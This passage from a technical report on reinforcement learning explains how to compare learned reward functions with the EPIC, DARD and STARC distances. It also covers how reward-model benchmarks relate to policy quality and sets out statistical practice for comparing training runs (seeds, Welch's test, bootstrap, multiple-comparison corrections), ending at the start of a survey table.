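EPIC can detect differences between rewards that a trained policy would not reveal. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a small grid world. Only one heavily penalises falling off a cliff, so the best routes differ if the agent sometimes slips. Policies trained without slipping would take the same best route under either reward, but the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27.

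### The regret bound

Here, regret is the true return lost by using the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two best policies. If either policy makes some transition up to 10 times as often, at any given time step, as it occurs in the coverage distribution, then $K$ is 10. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a second version covers continuous ones if the rewards are smooth enough.

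The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, so that returns lie between −100 and 100. With a distance of 0.1 and a perfect match ($K$ = 1), the bound is 160, out of a largest possible regret of 200. With $K$ = 10, the bound is 1,600, which is more than the largest possible regret, and guaranteeing a regret below 2 would require a distance below 0.000125. If the coverage distribution is uniform, $K$ could be as high as 40,000 in a 10-by-10 grid with four actions. The bound does imply that regret must approach zero as the distance does, provided the coverage distribution includes everything the two policies do.

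### Why low error on the data is not enough

A similar argument applies to ordinary prediction error. Let ε be the average absolute error of the learned reward over the training distribution, and suppose that no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either best policy as in that distribution. The average error along either policy's path is then at most $K\varepsilon$ per step, so the learned return of each policy is within $K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of its true return. The learned reward could therefore undervalue the truly best policy by that amount and overvalue its own favourite by the same amount, which gives

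$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

In the charging-pad example, suppose the corner accounts for 0.1% of the recorded steps. The error there is 2, so ε is only 0.002. But the policy spends 90% of its time in the corner, 900 times the share in the data, so its average error is 900 × 0.002 = 1.8 per step. Over 1,000 steps this adds up to 1,800, which equals the gap between its learned and true returns.

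If the data include every possible transition, then $K$ is finite and a small enough ε guarantees low regret. But no fixed ε above zero is small enough for every dataset, because a large error in a sufficiently rare state barely raises the average. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection to test sets, since a good result applies only to the distribution of the test data, and optimising the reward changes that distribution.

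This is a worst-case argument, so a reward with low error may still train an excellent policy. It also assumes that the optimiser finds the best policy for the learned reward, and a weaker optimiser might miss the corner. Experimenters can lower $K$ by adding the policy's own behaviour to the data, as continued feedback does, or by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. However, the argument requires a small error in the reward values themselves. High accuracy on comparisons is weaker evidence because it depends only on which segment has the higher total.

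### EPIC and the returns of trained policies

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC distances predict policy performance in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They learned one reward from the true reward values, one from simulated comparisons, and two from demonstrations with AIRL, a method that trains a reward and a policy together. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the distances fail as predictors. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

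The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions. The returns are averages over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better. In the changed maze, the wall is in a different position.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | True return | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
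| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the bad ones also failed in the changed maze. The policies that AIRL had trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, so the usual practice of testing the co-trained agent would not have revealed the problem. EPIC was less informative about the two good rewards. The one learned from comparisons had two to three times the EPIC distance of the other, but it trained a policy that was almost as good in the original maze and better in the changed one.

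Mirage had the smallest distance under the random and expert policies, because those policies rarely or never visited the remote spot. Only the mixture exposed the problem, because it combines the expert's ability to get around the wall with random wandering. An experimenter who doesn't already know where the error is can't be sure that a coverage distribution includes it.

### DARD and impossible transitions

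EPIC calculates the canonical form by combining states at random, so it needs the reward for transitions such as a robot jumping instantly across a room. A learned reward network was not trained on such transitions, and its outputs for them may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which keeps EPIC's Pearson distance but replaces the random states with plausible next states generated by a model of the environment.

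They compared both distances in two environments, using five seeds. In Bouncing Balls, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a simulated arm has to reach a target. The coverage distribution for the results below came from a random policy:

| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9.6 |
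| Bouncing Balls | True reward with shaping | 0.000 | 0.000 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from reward values | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | True reward with shaping | 0.000 | 0.000 | 78.4 |
| Reacher | Learned from reward values | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

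In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gave a distance of 0.69 to a learned reward that trained an excellent policy. In Reacher, it ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked the learned rewards correctly in both environments, but the size of its distances is hard to interpret. A reward with a distance of 0.110 trained a fairly good policy in Bouncing Balls, while one with a distance of 0.064 trained a very poor policy in Reacher, so no single threshold could separate good rewards from bad ones in both environments.

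These distances also can't measure how easy a reward is to optimise, because they ignore shaping by design. In Bouncing Balls, the shaped reward has zero distance from the true reward, yet it trained a clearly better policy than the true reward did, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.4 on the two returns.

DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay the same after the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues advise against using DARD when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as with a smooth reward and very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward can dominate the result.

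### STARC and its cost

EPIC gives only an upper bound on regret, so a large distance doesn't imply high regret. Skalse and colleagues prove both upper and lower bounds for their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). These bounds express regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible true returns. If all policies earn between 1,000 and 1,001, losing 1 point is the maximum regret, even though it is small compared with the returns.

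STARC also ignores differences in how a reward depends on chance. Suppose that an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Paying 1 for both outcomes has the same expected value as paying 2 for one and 0 for the other, so the best policy is the same. One STARC canonical form is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

Here $S'$ is a possible next state, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under any fixed policy π, such as a random one. The method then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two results. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

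Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The distance between the rewards in a pair had a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the same kind of norm. Squaring these correlations, EPIC accounted for about 61% of the variation in regret and STARC for 73%. These figures are for optimal policies in small environments, so they don't reflect the difficulties of training a neural network.

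Estimates are less accurate in continuous environments. On Reacher, STARC correctly ranked a shaped version of the true reward as closest to the true reward, followed by a reward with a second target, a random reward and the reversed reward. But the estimated distance to the shaped version was 0.90, when it should have been zero.

Researchers disagree about how much computation STARC saves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) argues that estimating $V^{\pi}$ can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which defeats the purpose of a direct comparison. Skalse and colleagues think it takes little, since π can be any policy and never changes. Evaluating a fixed random policy avoids the search for a good one, but in a large environment it still requires training another network.

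All these distances require a reference reward to compare with the learned one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for offline evaluation when a dataset includes the true rewards. No true reward exists for tasks such as doing a backflip or folding a shirt neatly. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward learned from a much larger set of human labels as the reference, but errors in that reward would then affect the distance.

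### Benchmark scores for language models

Researchers have studied the same question on a larger scale with language models, where a reward model scores written answers and a benchmark measures how often it scores the best answer highest. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from a language model. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then trained language models on 17 reward models with PPO. The benchmark helped to identify the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 generally produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also used 17 reward models and found that its own benchmark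 explained over 60% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while an existing one explained less than 10%. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy alone was a weak predictor of policy performance, but a score that also checks the reward model's reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with it on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict policy quality better than those of other benchmarks. The last three papers each report the best results for a measure they introduce, so independent tests would be more convincing.

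Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a second factor, reward variance, which is how widely the scores vary across the answers that the current policy is likely to give. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 rank two answers in the same order as 1 and 0, but they give the optimiser a much weaker signal. Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. In one experiment, which compared reward models with their outputs rescaled to a common scale, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training data, while accuracy had a correlation of −0.40. The average of the two measures had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the experiment compared only a few reward models, and the researchers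 had deliberately made one of them perfectly accurate with very low variance. The "true" reward also came from another reward model, not from human judgment. With longer training, accuracy mattered more, because policies trained on inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner and could get worse. Variance matters much less when a reward model only picks the best of several finished answers, which may be why benchmark accuracy predicted performance in that use so much better than in PPO training.

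## Run-to-run variation and tests for small differences

Two runs of the same program can produce very different policies, so a small difference between two methods' scores may be due to luck. How likely this is depends on how much scores vary between runs, how many runs each method has and whether those runs are independent.

### Why identical code gives different scores

A training program draws random numbers throughout a run, and the seed is the number that starts the sequence. These random numbers determine the networks' initial weights, the robot's starting position and the agent's exploratory actions. In preference learning, they also determine the choice of segments and, with some simulated teachers, the errors in the labels.

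Small early differences can grow because the agent collects its own training data. If a robot happens to stumble forward in its first few episodes, it gets more data about moving forward and may learn to run sooner. With a learned reward, the robot's behaviour also affects the comparisons and therefore the reward.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all of this variation. For example, graphics cards may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied such sources of variation one at a time. But even a repeatable run shows only how a method performs with one seed. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) add in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a fixed set of seeds may favour one algorithm over another.

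Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten Half-Cheetah agents with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave *t* = −9.09 and *p* = 0.0016.

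This shows that averages of five runs can be misleading, but not how often they are. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in about six of those splits the groups would differ at the 5% level by chance. The paper does not explain how the split was chosen.

### Different implementations of one algorithm

Different implementations of the same algorithm can affect results as much as the random seed does. Henderson and colleagues also tested three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size, using five runs each. The implementations' average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205 on Half-Cheetah, and 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on Hopper, so the one with the lowest return on Half-Cheetah had the highest on Hopper.

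In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, again with five runs each. They set the algorithm's parameters to match the original publication. Three implementations beat a professional human tester's score in 50% of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%. The developers of Tianshou, one of the weaker two, traced the problem to a misleading code example.

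The three better implementations differed significantly from one another in nine games. Chance would produce about three such results in 56 tests at the 5% level. In Atlantis, two of the implementations averaged 881,192 and 946,388 points, while the third averaged 2,088,141. The third allowed longer episodes, and its average fell to 848,218 when the researchers applied the same episode limit as in the other two. This change removed the significant differences in three of the nine games.

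Hundal and colleagues then used a different implementation to repeat an earlier study of the best settings for DDPG, an off-policy algorithm. Two of the three conclusions changed. The earlier study had found that one of three network sizes and one of three reward scales were clearly best, but the new runs showed no single best choice for either. The new implementation may be the reason, but the new runs also used different seeds, and five runs per setting can easily be too few to detect a real difference.

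Running more seeds can't correct for a difference in code. If a new preference-learning method uses one implementation of PPO and its baseline uses another, 100 runs of each would give a precise estimate of the combined effect of the method and the implementation, but wouldn't separate the two. Both methods therefore need the same optimiser code, episode limits and scoring procedure.

### Welch's t-test and the bootstrap

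Welch's t-test compares the gap between two averages with the gap that chance would typically produce. Unlike the ordinary t-test, it does not assume that both methods' scores vary equally. If the methods have averages $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, then

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}, \qquad v_i=\frac{s_i^2}{n_i}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{(v_1+v_2)^2}{\frac{v_1^2}{n_1-1}+\frac{v_2^2}{n_2-1}}$$

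The degrees of freedom, ν, account for the uncertainty in the standard deviations. With few runs, ν is small and *t* has to be larger to count as significant. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the methods were equally good.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, used the test to compare two versions of DDPG on Half-Cheetah. One explored by adding noise to the actions and the other by adding noise to the network's weights. Over five runs each, they averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The gap of 1,382 gives *t* = 1.85 with ν = 7.4 and a *p* of about 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

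The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from the runs themselves:

1. Draw five scores at random from the first method's five runs, allowing repeats, and average them.
2. Do the same for the second method, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and sort the differences.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

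If the interval excludes zero, the difference counts as significant. For the two versions of DDPG it did, although Welch's test found no significant difference. (The paper gives the interval as 795 to 2,692. Its means and standard deviations imply a lower limit of roughly 75, so 795 is probably a misprint.)

In another example, Colas and colleagues ran the same code under two labels, "Algo1" and "Algo2", and compared them over five seeds each. Welch's test gave *p* = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the gap was 259 to 1,564, so both tests gave a false positive.

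A test at the 5% level should find a false difference in one of every 20 comparisons of equal methods. To measure the actual rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time. Welch's test assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but the scores seemed to cluster around two values, which may explain why its rate was above 5%.

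The bootstrap produces too many false positives even when the scores are bell-shaped. Resampling five runs shrinks the standard error by a factor of √(4/5), making it about 11% too small. The method also doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. Together, these make the interval about 24% narrower than a t-test's, which raises the false-positive rate to about 12%, close to the measured rate.

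Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a significance level below 0.05 and advise against using the bootstrap on a single task with fewer than 20 runs.

### How many runs a small gap needs

Suppose that both methods' scores have a standard deviation of σ, and that the true gap between them is δ. With *n* runs per method, the standard error of the measured gap is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A significant result at the 5% level requires a gap of about 1.96 standard errors. To get one in 80% of experiments, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Solving for *n* gives

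$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a gap of 20 points takes about 9 runs per method, a gap of 10 points takes about 36, and a gap of 5 points takes about 142. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula slightly underestimates this number when *n* is small because it treats σ as known.

The next table shows what smaller experiments can detect, again with a standard deviation of 15. The last column gives the chance of a significant result if the true gap is 10 points:

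| Runs per method | Smallest significant gap | Chance of detecting a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 10% |
| 5 | 22 | 15% |
| 10 | 14 | 29% |
| 20 | 10 | 54% |
| 36 | 7 | 80% |

With five runs, a true gap of 10 points is statistically significant only when chance inflates the measured gap to at least 20 points. Experiments with few runs therefore miss most small improvements and overestimate the ones they detect.

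The standard deviation has to be estimated from earlier runs. Colas and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and can easily be 40% too low. In their example, a 40% error leads an experimenter to plan 7 runs per method when 17 are necessary. They recommend a pilot study of at least 20 runs, and then using more runs in the main experiment than the formula suggests.

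In their own comparison of DDPG versions, they calculated that 10 runs per version would be enough to detect a gap of 1,382 in about 80% of experiments. This assumes a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would need 12 runs per version by the formula above. With 10 runs each, the versions averaged 3,690 and 5,323, a significant difference. The paper reports *p* = 0.0037, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.011.

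### Combining runs from many tasks

Benchmarks with many tasks provide more scores without more runs per task. Agarwal and colleagues studied how to combine these scores, using 26 Atari games in which each agent gets only 100,000 steps of experience. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew smaller sets of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

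Researchers usually averaged each game's runs and reported the median of the 26 averages. This median varied so much that a clear estimate required 50 to 100 runs. It was also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's true advantage of 0.08 over a competitor.

The scoring procedure affected scores more than some of the differences between algorithms did. Some papers reported the best score an agent reached during training instead of its final score. CURL seemed better than an older algorithm, DER, largely because CURL's score was calculated this way. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far higher than CURL's published score.

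"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Suppose that eight scores are 5, 20, 50, 55, 75, 90, 95 and 410. The mean is 100, which is higher than every score except the 410 that raises it. The interquartile mean is (50 + 55 + 75 + 90)/4 = 67.5, and it would stay the same if the highest score were 4,100. The median would also stay the same, but it is calculated from only the middle two scores, while the interquartile mean uses the middle four.

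A stratified bootstrap measures the uncertainty of the interquartile mean. It resamples runs within each task, keeping the number of runs per task the same as in the original experiment, and then recalculates the interquartile mean. Repeating this many times gives an interval that describes how the result might vary with new seeds on the same tasks, but not with new tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals by training DER another 100 times, for a total of 200 runs. They drew 10,000 sets of each size from these runs and counted how often the 95% interval contained the value computed from all 200. The intervals were reliable with about 10 runs per task but too narrow with 3.

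This result is consistent with the advice of Colas and colleagues to use at least 20 runs, because they were testing one task at a time, while ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores. A preference-learning benchmark with ten runs on each of four tasks gives only 40 scores, and neither study checked that case.

With few tasks, the interquartile mean can also leave out whole tasks. If one of four tasks is much harder than the others, its ten scores are the lowest quarter, and the interquartile mean discards all of them. A method could then improve from 0% to 30% success on that task without changing its interquartile mean.

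A performance profile avoids this loss by showing the whole distribution. For each score τ, it plots the share of runs that did better:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of runs scoring above }\tau}{\text{total number of runs}}$$

If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method has a larger share of runs above any chosen score. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on which score matters. One method might reach 50 in more of its runs, while the other reaches 90 in more of its runs.

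The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y on the same task, averaged over tasks. The estimate for one task is the share of all pairs of an X run and a Y run that X wins, counting ties as half. If X's runs score 60, 70 and 80 and Y's score 50, 65 and 75, X wins 6 of the 9 pairs, or 67%.

This measure ignores the size of the gap, so a method that is always 0.1 points better gets 100%. But it shows how much two methods' scores overlap. If each method's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, the measure is 59% for a true gap of 5 points, 68% for 10 points and 83% for 20 points.

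Agarwal and colleagues applied it to Procgen, a set of 16 games, using ten published runs per game. Several methods reported as improvements had only a 50 to 70% chance of beating the earlier method, and one had a 40 to 50% chance. On six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on.

They also suggest the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. For normalised return, a natural target is 1. Scores above 1 then can't make up for failures on other tasks.

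### Rare failures, pairing and tuning

The interquartile mean can hide rare failures. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, found that about 5% of runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, failed badly on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including no failures. Without a failure in the sample, the average is too high and the measured variation too small, so a confidence interval can miss the true mean. On this task, the bootstrap needed about 20 runs to give accurate intervals, and an accurate estimate of the mean needed about 30.

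Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful for combining tasks of very different difficulty. On a single task, it would discard the failures even if they mattered most. When the reward is learned, a rare failure may mean that some runs produced a reward the policy could exploit, so experimenters should report individual scores or at least the number of failures.

They conclude that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 may not be enough when the scores are heavily skewed. They prefer the bootstrap unless the distribution justifies a t-interval, whereas Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test. With five or ten runs on one task, Welch's test is safer because the bootstrap interval is known to be too narrow. With 30 or more, the two usually agree, and the bootstrap also works for measures such as the interquartile mean.

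Patterson and colleagues also advise against using standard errors as error bars. With ten runs and a bell-shaped distribution, a bar extending one standard error on each side of the sample mean contains the true mean only about 66% of the time. A 95% interval would be more than twice as wide.

Comparing two separate intervals by eye can also be misleading. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, DDPG averaged 5,037 on Half-Cheetah (95% interval 3,664 to 6,574) and PPO averaged 3,043 (95% interval 1,920 to 4,165). The intervals overlap, but if they are taken at face value, the interval for the difference is roughly 150 to 3,800, which excludes zero. Experimenters should therefore calculate an interval for the difference itself.

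Pairing can make that interval narrower. If both methods run under the same random conditions, the experimenter can subtract their scores within each pair. With equal standard deviations σ and a correlation ρ between paired scores, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed, while a correlation of 0 does not reduce it. Using the same seed number does not guarantee a correlation. If one method has a larger network, it draws more random numbers at the start, so the environment may begin in a different state. Patterson and colleagues suggest using separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. In preference learning, researchers can also pair the methods by giving both the same labelled comparisons, provided that neither method selects which comparisons are labelled.

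Tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose an experimenter tries ten equally good settings of a new method, with five runs each and a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. Each average has a standard error of 6.7 points, and the highest of the ten averages will typically be about 10 points too high. The new method would then appear about 10 points better than an equally good baseline tested with only one setting. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias but not the advantage of better tuning, so the baseline should get at least as much tuning as the new method.

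### Several policies per learned reward

Policies trained on the same frozen reward are not independent runs, because they share its errors. To see how much this matters, write the score of policy *j* trained on reward *i* as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + p_{ij}$$

Here μ is the method's true average, $r_i$ is the effect of the particular reward, with variance $\sigma_R^2$, and $p_{ij}$ is the effect of the particular policy run, with variance $\sigma_P^2$. Averaging the $n_P$ policies for one reward reduces the second effect but not the first, so the average for one reward has a variance of $\sigma_R^2+\sigma_P^2/n_P$. Different rewards are independent, so averaging over $n_R$ of them gives

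$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_R}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_R\,n_P}$$

Suppose five policies are trained on each of ten rewards, as in the retraining study by McKinney and colleagues, and that the variance between rewards and the variance between policies trained on the same reward are both 100. The variance of the mean is 100/10 + 100/50 = 12, so its standard error is 3.5. Treating the 50 runs as independent would give a variance of 200/50 = 4 and a standard error of 2.0, which is too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The 50 runs estimate the mean only as precisely as about 17 independent runs would.

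The mistake greatly increases the number of false positives. A gap that seems to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is only 1.13 standard errors away, and chance produces a gap at least that large about 26% of the time, even with many runs.

The same 50 policy runs can be much more or less informative, depending on how they are divided:

| Learned rewards | Policies per reward | Standard error of the mean |
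|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 10.1 |

With a single reward, the standard error would be 10.1, but the experimenter couldn't estimate it because the 50 scores show only how much policies vary on that reward. An estimate from those scores would be 1.4.

New rewards are usually more useful than new policies, but they can cost more, especially when people provide the labels. If learning a reward costs $c_R$ and training a policy costs $c_P$, the most efficient number of policies per reward is

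$$n_P=\sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_P}\cdot\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_R^2}}$$

If the variances are equal and learning a reward function takes as many resources as training 16 policies, it is best to train four policies per reward function. If it takes only as many resources as training one policy, one policy per reward function is best.

The simplest valid analysis is Welch's test on the reward averages, which gives each method in the example ten scores, not 50. A bootstrap should resample each reward together with all its policies. Subtracting $\sigma_P^2/n_P$ from the variance of the reward averages gives an estimate of $\sigma_R^2$. If the averages have a variance of 120 and the policy scores within each reward have a variance of 100, the estimate is 120 − 100/5 = 100.

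Shared labels can also make runs statistically dependent. If ten reward networks learn from the same human comparisons, any peculiarities in those comparisons can affect all ten, and adding more network seeds won't average out the effect. An experiment with one set of labels can therefore support a conclusion about that set, but not about how the method would do with other people or other pairs.

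Test episodes also add error, though less when there are many policies. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points. In simulation, it is easy to reduce this error by running more test episodes, but that doesn't reduce the variation between policies or rewards.

If experimenters score only the co-trained agent, each run has one reward and one policy. The runs are independent if experimenters collect separate comparisons for each.

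### Several tasks and feedback budgets at once

Preference-learning papers often compare methods on several tasks at several feedback budgets. Five tasks and four budgets require 20 tests. If the methods are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Colas et al. and Patterson et al. both recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At the 5% level with 20 tests, a result is significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, even if the tests are related, but it makes real differences harder to detect. With eight tests, detecting a 10-point gap with a standard deviation of 15 takes 58 runs per method, instead of the 36 needed for a single test.

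The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences the experimenter reports. The experimenter sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05*k*/*m*, where *k* is its position in the list. That result and all those before it count as significant.

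For example, suppose that eight tests give these results:

| Position | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.00625 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.00625 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.640 | 0.00625 | 0.05 |

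Five results are significant without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for finding tasks to study further, and Bonferroni for a claim about a particular task, where a single false positive would matter. A claim that a method is better on every task needs no correction, because every test has to be significant.

Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the interquartile mean over all tasks at a single budget. They can then use the other results to describe where the difference comes from. Patterson and colleagues similarly recommend comparing fewer algorithms and asking a narrower question.

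### Significant, useful and equivalent

With enough runs, even a gap of 0.1 points becomes statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues therefore prefer confidence intervals to significance tests, and Patterson and colleagues also favour them because intervals show the size of the difference. A *p*-value of 0.05 also doesn't mean the finding has a 5% chance of being false. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which, under plausible assumptions, as many as 26% of findings at that level could be false.

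Hundal and colleagues add a requirement for size, calling one implementation better than another if its probability of improvement is above 50%, the 95% interval excludes 50% and the top of the interval is above 75%. Oddly, more uncertainty makes the last condition easier to satisfy. An estimate of 62% with an interval of 51 to 76% passes, while a more precise estimate of 70% with an interval of 66 to 74% fails. Requiring the bottom of the interval to exceed a chosen value would be stricter and would favor precise estimates.

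A clearer approach is to decide in advance what difference would matter, then compare the whole interval with it. If a gap of less than 5 points makes no practical difference, the possible conclusions are:

| Interval for the gap, new method minus old | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 to 14 | The new method is better by a useful amount |
| 1 to 12 | The new method is better, but perhaps not by a useful amount |
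| 1 to 4 | The new method is better, but the gain is too small to matter |
| −3 to 3 | The methods are equivalent for practical purposes |
| −4 to 16 | The experiment is inconclusive |

A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal. With five runs of each method and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval extends 22 points on either side of the measured difference. Even if both methods had the same measured average, one could truly be 20 points better.

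To show equivalence, an experimenter has to rule out differences larger than a chosen margin Δ in both directions. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap of −Δ or lower and one against a gap of +Δ or higher. Both succeed when the 90% interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. If the methods really are equal, an 80% chance of success requires about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.645+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

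runs per method. With a standard deviation of 15, this is 39 runs for a margin of 10 points and 155 for a margin of 5.

To support the claim that a new method needs only half as many comparisons, an experimenter usually has to show only that the new method with 500 comparisons isn't worse than the old one with 1,000 by more than the margin. This takes a single one-sided test, so the 1.28 in the formula becomes 0.84. A margin of 5 points then requires 112 runs per method if the two really perform equally well. The experimenter must choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any two methods will seem equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

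## What published comparisons report

Papers that compare preference-learning methods typically train each method three to ten times per task. With so few runs, readers need to know what the error bars measure and how the experimenters chose settings, checkpoints and tasks, but papers often leave out some of this.

The table covers twelve papers, eight of them from 2025 and 2026. They include influential early studies and span online and offline training, with labels from programs, people and VLMs. The selection can illustrate reporting practices but can't show how common they are, because it is neither random nor complete. The table includes one method this report has not yet described. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an agent that plans ahead with learned models of the environment, the reward and the long-term value, and gives a bonus to plans about which these models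 are uncertain.

| Study | Tasks | Comparisons | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | 8 MuJoCo; 7 Atari | 350 to 1,400; 3,300 and 5,500 | 5; 3; only 1 with human labels |
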